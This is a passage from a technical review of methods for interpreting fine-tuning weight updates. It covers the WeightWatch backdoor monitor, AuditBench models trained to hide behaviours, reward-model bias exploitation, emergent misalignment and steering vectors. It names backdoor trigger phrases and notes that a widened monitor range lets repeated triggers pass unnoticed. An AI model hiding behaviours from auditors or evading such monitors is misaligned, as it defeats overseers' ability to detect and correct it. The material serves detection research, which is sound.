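In their WeightWatch method, Zhong and Raghunathan use the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection. For each matrix, they compute ΔW and keep the output directions u with the 20 largest singular values, which gives 40 directions per layer. They leave out the last three layers for numerical reasons, so a 32-layer model such as Llama-2 7B has 1,160 monitored directions.

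Monitoring then works as follows:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. After each layer, compute the cosine similarity between the residual stream at every word fragment and each of that layer's directions. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
2. Record the lowest and highest value for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's text and the model's replies.
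3. Flag a new conversation if any value falls outside its range by more than 0.01.
4. Widen the range to include the new value, so a later use of the same trigger may pass unnoticed.

False alarms become rarer as the range covers more ordinary conversations. After n − 1 of them, the chance that the next one sets a record on a given direction, high or low, is 2/n, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 45,000 conversations and two ranges per direction, this bound is about 10 percent. The measured rate for backdoored models was below 1 percent, probably because the same unusual conversations set records on many directions at once.

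Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored models on prompts containing the secret phrase, or trigger. They also tested "unlearned" models, which have been trained further to forget a topic or stop producing certain content, on questions about that topic.

| Fine-tuned model | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, LoRA, four models | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
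| Backdoor, LoRA, any of three triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoors, full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors, poisoned human feedback, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93 to 100 percent detection, which excludes the LoRA model's 67 percent. They attribute its low score to two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chat and so widened the normal range. When they retrained the model with rarer triggers, detection before the reply rose from 27 to 53 percent, but detection by the end rose only from 67 to 70 percent, so common trigger words explain only part of the shortfall.

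Detection also depended on the quality of the training data. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models was trained on small, inconsistent data and became incoherent. By the end of the reply, the detection rates for the three trigger types were 99, 56 and 73 percent in those models, compared with 100, 100 and 93 percent after Zhong and Raghunathan rebuilt the data. The earlier rates were probably lower because the incoherent models had changed in many ways besides the backdoor, and those changes took up some of the top 20 places.

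### What a detection shows

A flag means that the residual stream pointed unusually far along a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output. The changed weights may not have caused this, because the stream also contains the base model's contributions. The test doesn't use the input directions v, which determine what the changed weights respond to.

Some evidence ties the signal to fine-tuning in particular. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the SVD of the fine-tuned matrices without subtracting the base model, detection on the five models with poisoned feedback stayed at 100 percent for two but fell to 45, 43 and 7 percent for the others, even with about 10 percent false alarms allowed. Separating the change into directions also helped. A simpler monitor that measured only how far the activations had moved from the base model's detected between 11 and 97 percent of triggered prompts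 in the same five models. The poisoned training had also taught these models to refuse harmful requests, and the simpler monitor didn't separate that change from the backdoor.

The paper reports no test with random directions. A trigger phrase is unusual text, and with more than a thousand directions monitored, some random ones might also show unusual values when it appears. Without that control, it is hard to say how much of the detection depends on using the dominant directions.

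In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoors did not work properly until about step 250 of training, but for models with a single trigger word the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. The flagged directions therefore seem to track the trigger, which training had begun to make distinctive, rather than the harmful compliance that follows. This kind of detection shows that a direction correlates with a type of input, but only an ablation could show that the direction produces the behaviour.

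The strongest single example comes from a model whose trigger was "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Zhong and Raghunathan paired each of 313 harmful prompts with a harmless prompt of similar form, and compared them all with and without the trigger. One direction in the attention output of layer 4 cleanly separated the prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. This fits the feature reading, since the direction responds to one recognisable property, the trigger, and does not respond to harmfulness, which often accompanies it. Principal component analysis of the activations separated the same groups only when the data included many triggered prompts, and failed with ten.

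But this direction had only the twelfth largest singular value in its matrix, so its size was a poor guide to its importance for the backdoor. An auditor who looked only at the top one or two directions of each matrix would have missed it, and one who didn't know the trigger would have had no reason to single it out.

### Labelling the directions of ordinary models

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to interpret the directions of three chat models fine-tuned for many purposes, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on the same million conversations and found the conversations with the highest and lowest cosine similarity to each direction. From the 30 conversations at each extreme, they gave ten to GPT-5.1, which described in at most ten words what the ten had in common.

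The three models processed identical conversations, so differences between their labels must come from the models. Some of the labels match known differences between the models. Qwen had 26 directions with "emoji" in the label, OLMo had one and Llama had two. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50 percent of its replies, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. Qwen had the most emoji directions and used emojis most often, but the number of directions doesn't predict the order of OLMo and Llama.

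The developers of OLMo published its fine-tuning data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the labels against it. They classified 3,000 samples from each of the two datasets. Assistant refusals made up about 1 percent or less of the data but appeared in the labels of 16 directions. Marketing text made up 4 to 6 percent and appeared in two, while politics made up 2 to 4 percent and appeared in none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that including data on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. Mathematics, for example, made up 5 to 8 percent of OLMo's data, but the model solved only 8.5 percent of the problems in a standard test of school mathematics. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the absence of a direction for a topic is weak evidence that the topic was missing from the training data.

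Many labels describe where the text broke off instead of naming a concept, as in "Truncations occur mid-sentence, highlighting boundary words or fragments." The Llama direction with that label would look like a political feature to a reader who saw only its most extreme conversation, which concerned Chinese political ideology. Only one of the other nine conversations was about the same subject. The rest included programming questions, Japanese translation, a menu request and a Ukrainian question about the First World War.

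The labels also depend on which conversations are used. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the million chats, it can't be among the extreme examples, and the auditor won't find it. An auditor using weight directions doesn't need to train a dictionary on the right data, as a sparse autoencoder requires, but still needs text that shows what the directions represent.

Broad fine-tuning may also make the top directions of ΔW less informative. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, took the SVD of whole weight matrices before and after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Both kinds of training multiplied almost all the larger singular values by nearly the same factor. If training only scaled a matrix from W to αW, the difference would be ΔW = (α − 1)W. Its leading directions would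 be those of the base model, so labelling them would describe what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

He and Cao also found that training rotated the input and output singular vectors of each matrix in almost the same way, and they argue that this rotation encodes what the model learned. But any small change to a matrix would produce a similar pattern, because it mainly mixes singular vectors whose singular values are close and rotates their input and output sides by nearly equal angles. The similarity between the two rotations is therefore weak evidence for their claim, although the individual angles could still carry information.

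### Naming directions without example inputs

CLIP, the model that matches images with text, allows directions to be named more directly because images and phrases share one activation space. *From Weights to Concepts* uses this to name output directions of individual attention heads. The study fine-tuned the last four layers of CLIP's image network on photographs of flowers, pets or birds, both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. For each head, it multiplied the value and output matrices, which gives the map from the head's input to its output, and took the SVD of the change in this product.

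The naming procedure maps a singular vector into the shared space and approximates it as a sum of five phrases with positive weights, drawn from ConceptNet, a database of about 1.35 million concepts. It favors phrases that reconstruct the vector well and are similar to those already chosen, because the phrases that best reconstruct a vector are often unrelated to one another. It needs no example images for individual directions, though it uses the average activation over a large image collection to align the image and text parts of the space.

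The flower model yielded plant names, such as "oriental photinia". After training on pets, the phrases included "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau", and after training on birds, "black catbird" and "chiffchaff". To measure how common this was, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini whether each set of five phrases was relevant to the training domain. It answered yes for most directions in all three domains and with both kinds of fine-tuning.

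The judgement was lenient in two respects. The reward for similarity makes each set of phrases look coherent even if the direction behind it isn't, and with a yes-or-no question, a vaguely related set gets the same credit as an exact match. A useful null baseline would be to ask the flower question about the pet model's directions, or about CLIP's singular vectors before fine-tuning, and see how often the judge still says yes.

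Even if a high share of the directions are relevant, there is a simpler explanation than newly learned features. The output side of a gradient consists of error signals, which in a network's last layers point towards the correct answer and away from the wrong ones. If training compares images with the names of flower species, as is normal for CLIP, the error signals are mixtures of the activation vectors for those names. The output directions of ΔW will then resemble flower names from the first step, whatever the network later learns about petals or leaves. The names are therefore good evidence of the fine-tuning task, but weaker evidence that each direction represents a separate concept.

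### Keeping only the largest piece of each update

If the leading direction captures the main thing a model learned in fine-tuning, a model that keeps only this direction should still show what it learned. One team tested this on AuditBench, a set of 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. AuditBench's makers used LoRA to install the behaviours and then trained the models not to admit to them.

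The team found that most of the adapters' weight differences had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, so a value of 1.5 means that the largest component holds two-thirds of the squared size. They suspected that the largest component of each ΔW carried the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones carried the training to conceal it. To test this, they reduced every ΔW to rank one and asked the resulting model 15 general questions about its quirks, worded in various ways. A second language model read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

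The audit's success depended heavily on how the models had learned the behaviour. Half of them had learned it from synthetic documents describing it, and the audit succeeded on these 85 to 98 percent of the time. The other half had learned it from chat transcripts demonstrating it, and the success rate for these was 18 to 38 percent, close to what auditors achieve without the method.

The team offers two explanations, and the data don't distinguish between them. The models trained on transcripts had less concentrated weight differences, so the behaviour and its concealment may have shared the same singular pieces. As theory predicts, SVD mixes mechanisms unless one is much stronger than the others. But the models also differed in how well they could describe themselves. Before the concealment training, models trained on documents confessed 59 percent of the time, compared with 10.5 percent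 for those trained on transcripts. A truncated model that has the hidden behaviour but can't describe it would fail this audit, even if its leading direction carried the behaviour perfectly. The team also says it hasn't verified its account of what each piece does. A direct test would be to keep only the smaller pieces and see whether the model hides a behaviour it no longer has.

The team also tried a model with many trained behaviours. Its makers had taught it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. There were 52 such biases, including a preference for numbers with a decimal place, so the model might recommend 15.0 push-ups. The number of biases the auditor identified in its ten guesses depended on how many pieces of each ΔW the team kept:

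| Pieces kept | Biases identified | Did the auditor suspect reward models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

This was a brief, preliminary experiment on one model, but it fits the other evidence. The top directions were easiest to read when training had added one narrow thing, such as a trigger or a family of flower names, and harder to read when it had added dozens of behaviours or reshaped the model for general use. The number of behaviours isn't the only factor, since most audits of the transcript-trained models in AuditBench failed even though each model has only one hidden behaviour. An auditor also doesn't know in advance how many behaviours to expect, so a failure at rank one can't rule out a hidden behaviour.

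### Spurious cues in the smaller pieces

Keeping fewer pieces can also remove unwanted behaviour. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, studied shortcuts, which are cues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. For instance, a model trained to detect toxic comments may treat any mention of a minority group as a sign of toxicity. They fully fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four classification tasks with known shortcuts. They measured each model's reliance on the shortcut as its accuracy on examples where the cue points to the right answer minus its accuracy on examples where the cue points to the wrong one.

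Next, Sun and Troitskii kept only the largest singular values of each ΔW. For every combination of model and task, some cutoff between 5 and 20 percent reduced the accuracy gap by 23 to 68 percent while lowering overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. The abstract reports a reduction of up to fivefold, but a 68 percent cut is about threefold. They describe the method as needing no labels, which is true of the truncation itself, but they chose the best cutoff for each case by looking at the gap, which requires knowing each example's group.

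Sun and Troitskii's controls show that it matters which singular values are kept. When they kept the smallest pieces instead, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap closed, and a random selection gave results in between. LoRA adapters of rank 16 to 256 stayed about as biased as the fully fine-tuned model, so a low-rank update is not enough to remove the bias. Sun and Troitskii propose that unrestricted fine-tuning puts the broad task in the large pieces and the weaker, less consistent shortcut in the small ones.

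A simpler explanation is that truncation partly restores the base model, which had never learned the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii built a case where this is all that happens. They added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive one, so the marker alone predicted the label. The fine-tuned model relied on it and scored about 51 percent on a balanced test, against 87 percent for the base model. As they removed more of the update, accuracy rose and the gap shrank until they were back at the base model. In the four natural tasks, the gap shrank while accuracy stayed level, which suggests that truncation removed the shortcut more selectively. They acknowledge, though, that each result may mix selective removal with a partial return to the base model, and they haven't examined what the individual directions respond to.

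Even if their account is right, it gives only limited support to the feature reading. In a matrix with 3,584 singular values, the top 5 percent is still about 180 directions, so the experiment separates two large groups and doesn't assign a meaning to any single direction. The experiment also shows a risk for auditors, because the shortcut seems to sit mostly among the directions that an audit of the top few would skip. The shortcut is a feature in the usual sense, since it is a learned response to a recognisable property of the input.

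### Training a model to describe the difference

Another approach is to learn the meaning of weight differences from examples. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 rank-one LoRA updates, each of which made a model bring up one topic, such as basketball, when a message began with a secret code. They then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these updates. This adapter was meant to make a fine-tuned model name its topic when asked what it had been trained on, even when the question did not include the code.

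On 100 held-out updates, the descriptions scored 4.76 on a five-point scale of similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.38 for asking the fine-tuned model 20 questions without the adapter. The adapter also worked with a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character in the text, and with updates of higher rank. With full fine-tuning, the results were good for one model and worse for another. But an adapter trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for recovering the headline behind a set of news stories, and vice versa, so each adapter may have learned what kind of answer to expect as much as how to read weights.

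Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a 70-billion-parameter model and a much wider range of behaviours, and added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. On AuditBench, an auditor with their adapter succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool. With the adapter, a replication of the reward-model exploiter reported 16 of its 52 biases, compared with only two without it. Training had instilled 15 of the 16 directly, and the other arose through generalisation. Even with the adapter, the model never stated the aim that united the biases, which was to score well with reward models. The 16 can't be compared directly with the three found by truncation, because Shenoy and colleagues counted biases reported over 100 questions, while the truncation team allowed only ten guesses.

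Neither method uses SVD, so neither can show which directions of an update carry the meaning. Their success shows that the changed model contains information about what fine-tuning taught it, and that a trained adapter can put some of it into words. However, a fluent description may come mostly from the adapter's training rather than from the update. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) report in *Imprint Reader* that earlier describers readily make up descriptions of updates that contain no information. To discourage this, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to describe updates temporarily added to its weights. In a quarter of the training examples, they added either nothing or random noise, and the correct response was to report no new knowledge or behaviour.

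Their tests were also stricter. The questions gave no hint of the topic. Each update was meant to teach the model either a specific fact or a behaviour, and they used only updates shown to have done so, so a wrong description couldn't be due to failed training. Even with 100 attempts per update, the reader described 2 percent of the new facts and 16 percent of the new behaviours correctly. The right update did help the reader a little, making each word fragment of the true description on average about 13 percent more probable than another update of the same type did.

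## Fine-tuning with updates restricted to rank one

The leading singular directions of an ordinary fine-tuning update can be hard to interpret because training may make many changes at once, and SVD can mix them together. Some researchers avoid this problem by using rank-one LoRA, which makes the update to each adapted weight matrix a single outer product, ΔW = baᵀ, so its dominant direction is the whole update.

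### One reading direction and one writing direction

For an incoming activation x, the adapter adds b(a·x) to the matrix's output. Training sets both a, the reading direction, and b, the writing direction. The dot product a·x is a single number for each token that measures how strongly the adapter acts there, so researchers can study the adapter like a neuron, by collecting the passages where this number is largest. Unlike a neuron's output, the number doesn't pass through a nonlinear function, so it is often negative, in which case the adapter subtracts a multiple of b.

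Adapters of higher rank have no such definite directions because, as in a two-layer linear network, many different pairs of matrices give the same ΔW, and the values passed between the two matrices differ from pair to pair. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) point out that at rank one only the scale and sign remain free. They add that even a well-defined direction may be uninterpretable, because it has to carry everything that matrix learned in fine-tuning.

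### Rank-one adapters for reasoning

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-one adapters for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 chains of reasoning from DeepSeek R1. Each of the model's 64 layers had adapters on its three MLP matrices and four attention matrices, 448 in all. Together, the adapters had less than 0.03 percent as many trainable parameters as the base model, but they recovered most of the gain from fine-tuning all the parameters.

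| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The recovery rates are less precise than they look because only a few questions separate the rank-one model from the fully fine-tuned one. On AIME, the base model answers 7 of 30 problems correctly, the rank-one model 15 and the fully fine-tuned model 18. On GPQA Diamond, the rank-one model trails the fully fine-tuned one by 2 of 198 questions.

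To find out what each adapter responds to, Ward and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the 64 passages that activated the adapter most strongly and asked for a short description and a judgement of how well it fitted. GPT-5-mini rated 22 percent of the adapters as cleanly interpretable, about the same rate as for MLP neurons in the base model. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 adapter activations together. GPT-5-mini rated 62 percent of its roughly 2,000 features as cleanly interpretable, including one for "Hmm" and one for "is" in mathematical definitions.

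The clearest features therefore combine several adapters, often from different layers, while a single rank-one direction usually responds to a mixture of things. Part of the improvement is expected, since sparse autoencoders are designed to separate mixtures. The comparison with neurons also doesn't show how much of the 22 percent is due to training. Measuring that would require labeling random reading directions at the same places in the network.

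These labels describe what the adapters read, and the evidence about what they write is weaker. Ward and colleagues added the writing directions to the model's activations, but the results were inconclusive. The effect was noticeable only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to produce "Wait" and go back over its reasoning.

Ablations gave a clearer result. When Ward and colleagues removed all the attention adapters, the model got worse but still beat the base model. When they removed all the MLP adapters, it did badly on all three benchmarks and fell below the base model on one. The MLP adapters evidently matter more, although there are fewer of them (192 against 256). However, the two groups were trained together, so some of the damage from removing the MLP adapters may come from attention adapters receiving activations unlike those they were trained on.

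### Whether the update needs a reading direction

An even simpler intervention drops the reading direction and adds the same vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream at every word fragment. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning nearly matched full fine-tuning on mathematics for almost every model and dataset, and that LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors at all layers together matched full fine-tuning. A vector at any single layer fell short when the model sampled its answers at random, but several single-layer vectors did match when the model always chose its most likely next word fragment.

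Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, studied where the reading direction matters. They improved a model by reinforcement learning, then trained steering vectors to make the original model imitate the improved one. One vector per layer recovered over 85 percent of the gain on most tasks. Fixed vectors worked well in early and middle layers but poorly near the output. Letting the vector's strength vary with the activation improved results in those late layers, while adding the same number of parameters that did not depend on the activation gave no improvement. A plausible reason is that later layers can give a vector added early different effects in different contexts, whereas a vector added late has few layers after it and so needs its own reading direction.

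### The emergent misalignment direction

Researchers have also used rank-one adapters to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training models to write insecure code without warning the user. In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, and a second language model judges which answers are coherent but misaligned with human values.

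Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model with only nine rank-one adapters, trained on bad medical advice. They found a direction for misalignment by subtracting the average residual stream over the model's aligned answers from the average over its misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made its answers misaligned. Removing it from the activations of other fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, even when those models had higher-rank adapters or different training data.

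They also trained a model with a single rank-one adapter. Its writing direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction, but the two had similar downstream effects. Two random directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.014, so the overlap may be more than chance. Still, the misalignment direction accounts for only 0.16 percent of that writing direction's squared length.

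Later layers can explain the mismatch. Suppose a later MLP layer has a neuron that reads a direction r and writes the misalignment direction m. An adapter that writes r adds nothing along m in its own layer, but the neuron then responds to r by writing m. Comparing the adapter's writing direction with a list of known features would not reveal the misalignment that the adapter causes.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the feature reading, in which the update's output direction represents what the model learned. It is compatible with a looser form, in which m is the feature and the adapter is one of several possible ways to activate it. The functional-mode reading fits more directly because it describes the update by how the model's responses change. But a functional description of this adapter would be incomplete without m, which connects it to other misaligned models.

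Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found less agreement between models. They compared misalignment directions from models trained on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, after rescaling the activations so that directions along which activations always vary a lot would not inflate the similarity. The code and medical directions had a similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from different training runs on the same insecure code scored 0.75 to 0.84. Without the rescaling, the similarity between the financial and sports directions was 0.57 instead of 0.04. Some of the apparent convergence between misaligned models may therefore reflect how activations vary in general.

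Their ablation gave similar results. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, and removing the direction taken from insecure-code models was also ineffective.

### Different directions with the same effect

Cai and colleagues found something similar to the 0.04 result. They trained eight steering vectors per layer in sequence, each perpendicular to the earlier ones, and tested each set alone. The first set was the most accurate, at 67.5 percent on a science benchmark, but the later sets also worked, and the eighth reached 62.0 percent.

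Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied tasks in which a model must infer a fact that its training data never state. In one task, the model sees inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless codename and must describe the function. A single steering vector, added wherever the codename appears, can teach the model to do this. The vector had very low similarity to the difference between the activations for the function's real name and those for the codename, although one would expect the two to be similar. Vectors from training runs with different random seeds also had little in common.

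*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from tests on two models and five traits that behaviour alone cannot show which concept a steering vector represents, because many different vectors produce the same behaviour. The vectors do work, and only their interpretation is in doubt. However, Cai and colleagues found that the directions for a given task and base model were largely consistent across teacher models and methods of imitation, so some training procedures may favour one of the many possible solutions.

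The same caution applies to how a direction changes during training. Turner and colleagues had linked a sudden rotation of a rank-one adapter's writing direction to the onset of emergent misalignment. Masiak and colleagues cite a later finding that the rotation also occurs in training on harmless data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tracked a single rank-one adapter while training a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The adapter's direction turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but the model's behaviour changed at a different time. In later phases the direction oscillated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

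### General and narrow solutions

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (ICLR 2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues examined why a model trained on bad medical answers tends to become misaligned in general, when it could fit those answers by learning only to give bad medical advice. They found that this narrow solution exists and also has its own direction, but that a model learns it only if training penalises changes to its answers on other subjects.

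They compared the two solutions on efficiency, meaning how low the training loss gets for a given size of change, and stability, meaning how little the loss rises when noise perturbs the solution. The general solution did better on both. Training starts from no change, so a solution that lowers the loss with a small change has an early advantage.

If this is right, the dominant direction of a fine-tuning update depends on what the base model already represents as well as the training data. An auditor who found the general misalignment direction would learn that the model had become misaligned, but not that its training data were about medicine.

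Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, offer a different explanation. Features in superposition overlap, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. If a harmful feature has a similarity of 0.3 with the feature that training targets, adding 10 units of the target also adds 3 units of the harmful one. On this account the harm is a side effect that may not help lower the loss, whereas Soligo, Turner and colleagues' account implies that general misalignment does help. Removing the harmful component during training and measuring the loss could help distinguish the two.

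### Whether adapters add new features

Both explanations assume that fine-tuning mostly uses features that the base model already has. Prasanth K (2026) argues in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* that adapters work in a largely separate part of activation space. The study trained adapters of rank 4 to 32 on the attention matrices of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, then trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between the adapted and base models' activations. It compared the features of these autoencoders with those of existing autoencoders for the base model. The main 256 directions of the two sets were about 74 degrees apart on average, and a typical adapter feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with its closest base feature.

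Random directions would give nearly the same numbers. By a calculation that is not in the paper, two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space are about 77 degrees apart on average, and the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given one has a similarity of about 0.067. The paper gives the chance value as roughly zero, which is right for one pair of directions but not for the best match among thousands. The adapter features are therefore slightly closer to the base model's features than chance, and about as far from them as they would be if most of the adapter autoencoder's entries had barely moved from random starting values.

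The base model's autoencoders also reconstructed the activation differences badly, with errors larger than the differences. They were trained to reconstruct whole activations and add a constant offset when doing so, so they would do poorly on differences whether or not the features were new. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study used one random seed and didn't compare two autoencoders for the same base model. The adapters left the model's answers to test prompts unchanged, so the study can't connect any of the features to behaviour.

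### What a forced rank can show

A rank-one experiment shows that one direction per matrix can be enough to produce a behaviour, but not that unrestricted training would use that direction or even produce the same behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code with adapters of increasing rank. The share of misaligned answers to the open-ended questions fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 7.4 percent at rank 8, 5.1 percent at rank 32 and 1.3 percent at rank 64. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3 percent.

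The average change in activations had a cosine similarity with the misalignment direction of 0.17 at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 with full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning moved the activations slightly away from the misalignment direction. Full fine-tuning on secure code also gave a negative value, so the negative sign isn't specific to insecure code.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so training strengthens the existing misalignment direction instead. Consistent with this, the rank-1 model wrote insecure code less often than the rank-64 model (1.4 versus 5.4 percent), though these rates were noisy. The rank restriction changed what the model learned here, but the effect may be specific to this setting, since models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed little misalignment at any rank.

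The result was different for full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which made about 22 percent of answers misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest singular components of the update, misalignment rose steadily with the number they kept, so no single component accounted for the effect. Yet removing one direction from the activations of such a model halved its misalignment. A change spread over many weight directions can therefore depend on one activation direction, which is another reason not to infer the rank of an update from a steering experiment.

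Pushing on the direction can also have different effects during training and afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the misalignment direction. Misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 percent, whereas pushing along random directions gave 15 to 19 percent. Probably, training strengthened the direction to compensate for the push, and the extra strength remained once the push ended.

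Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can settle on one direction without a rank-one restriction. They put a rank-64 adapter on one MLP matrix of the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 and recorded the vectors it added at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage. On the three tasks they checked, nearly all the vectors pointed along the same line. Adding their average as a fixed vector reproduced some of the learned behaviour, though it generalised less well than the adapter.

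This doesn't prove that the weight change was close to rank one. If all the incoming activations share a large common component c, the adapter will add roughly ΔW·c everywhere, whatever the rank of ΔW. The singular values of ΔW would settle the question. The tasks were also narrow, and the adapter changed only one layer. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* reports a similar limit in a 32-billion-parameter coding model, where a single-layer adapter was enough to cause broad misalignment, but steering vectors extracted from it reproduced only part of the effect.

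Masiak and colleagues developed a compromise between rank-one and ordinary adapters. Their adapters have many pairs of reading and writing directions, but only the few pairs with the largest positive activations act on each word fragment. This selection prevents the mixing that makes ordinary higher-rank adapters ambiguous. They used such an adapter to give the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model a backdoor that makes it repeat a hateful phrase when a tag appears in the prompt.

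They then searched for a set of pairs that could produce the backdoor on its own and whose removal would eliminate it. With adapters on nine layers, the typical set contained about 300 of the 4,032 pairs, compared with more than two-thirds of the directions in an ordinary adapter of the same rank. Removing the 300 left the model's ability to follow instructions almost intact, and removing 300 random pairs left the backdoor working. Even this simple behaviour was therefore spread over hundreds of directions when training could use that many. Not all of them were essential, since in a related experiment Masiak and colleagues found several different sets that could each produce the backdoor.

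## Reconstructing output changes from update directions

Different weight changes can produce the same behaviour, so a direction's position in the weights is a poor guide to its role. Researchers can measure the role directly by splitting the training path into directions and calculating how much of the change in the network's outputs each one accounts for. Honarvar does this with a method called Mode Dynamics, which extends the functional-mode interpretation from modular arithmetic to images and ordinary text.

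### From recorded updates to output changes

The method needs a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T saved during training. It then has five steps:

1. Subtract each checkpoint from the next to get the updates vₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ, and stack them as the columns of a matrix.
2. Apply SVD to the matrix. The resulting directions in parameter space, u₁, u₂, and so on, are the modes. The amplitude aₖ,ₜ = uₖ·vₜ is the distance that update t moved the network along mode k, and each update is exactly the sum of aₖ,ₜuₖ over all the modes.
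3. Calculate how a unit move along each mode would change the outputs: φₖ(x, θₜ) = J(x, θₜ)·uₖ. The Jacobian J is the table of rates at which each output for input x changes with each parameter.
4. Multiply this effect by the amplitude to get the mode's realised contribution, gₖ,ₜ(x) = aₖ,ₜφₖ(x, θₜ).
5. Add up the contributions over all modes and updates. The total should approximate the change in outputs, f(x, θ_T) − f(x, θ₀).

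φₖ is a Jacobian-vector product, which a program can compute without building the whole Jacobian. One way is to move the parameters slightly along uₖ and divide the change in the outputs by the size of the step. Xu takes a similar step but keeps only the squared length of the change in the residual stream, whereas φₖ contains the signed change in every output.

A mode's effect on the output depends on the current parameters, so it has to be recalculated along the path. Suppose a network with two parameters outputs p·q·x, and training raises both together from 0.1 to 1. For x = 1, the output rises by 0.99. The whole path lies along one mode, but multiplying that mode's initial effect by the total distance gives a rise of only 0.18. Recalculating the effect at each of nine equal steps gives 0.90.

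If the steps are small, the total over all the modes has to come close to the true change, because the modes together make up the updates exactly. The informative test is therefore how few modes are enough. Honarvar ranks them in two ways. The motion ranking orders modes by the sum of their squared amplitudes, as an SVD of the updates does. The output ranking adds up each mode's contributions over selected stages of training and orders modes by the squared size of the total. Each reconstruction is scored by R², which compares it with the trained network's own outputs, not with the correct answers. R² is 1 for a perfect match and can fall below 0.

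### Small networks

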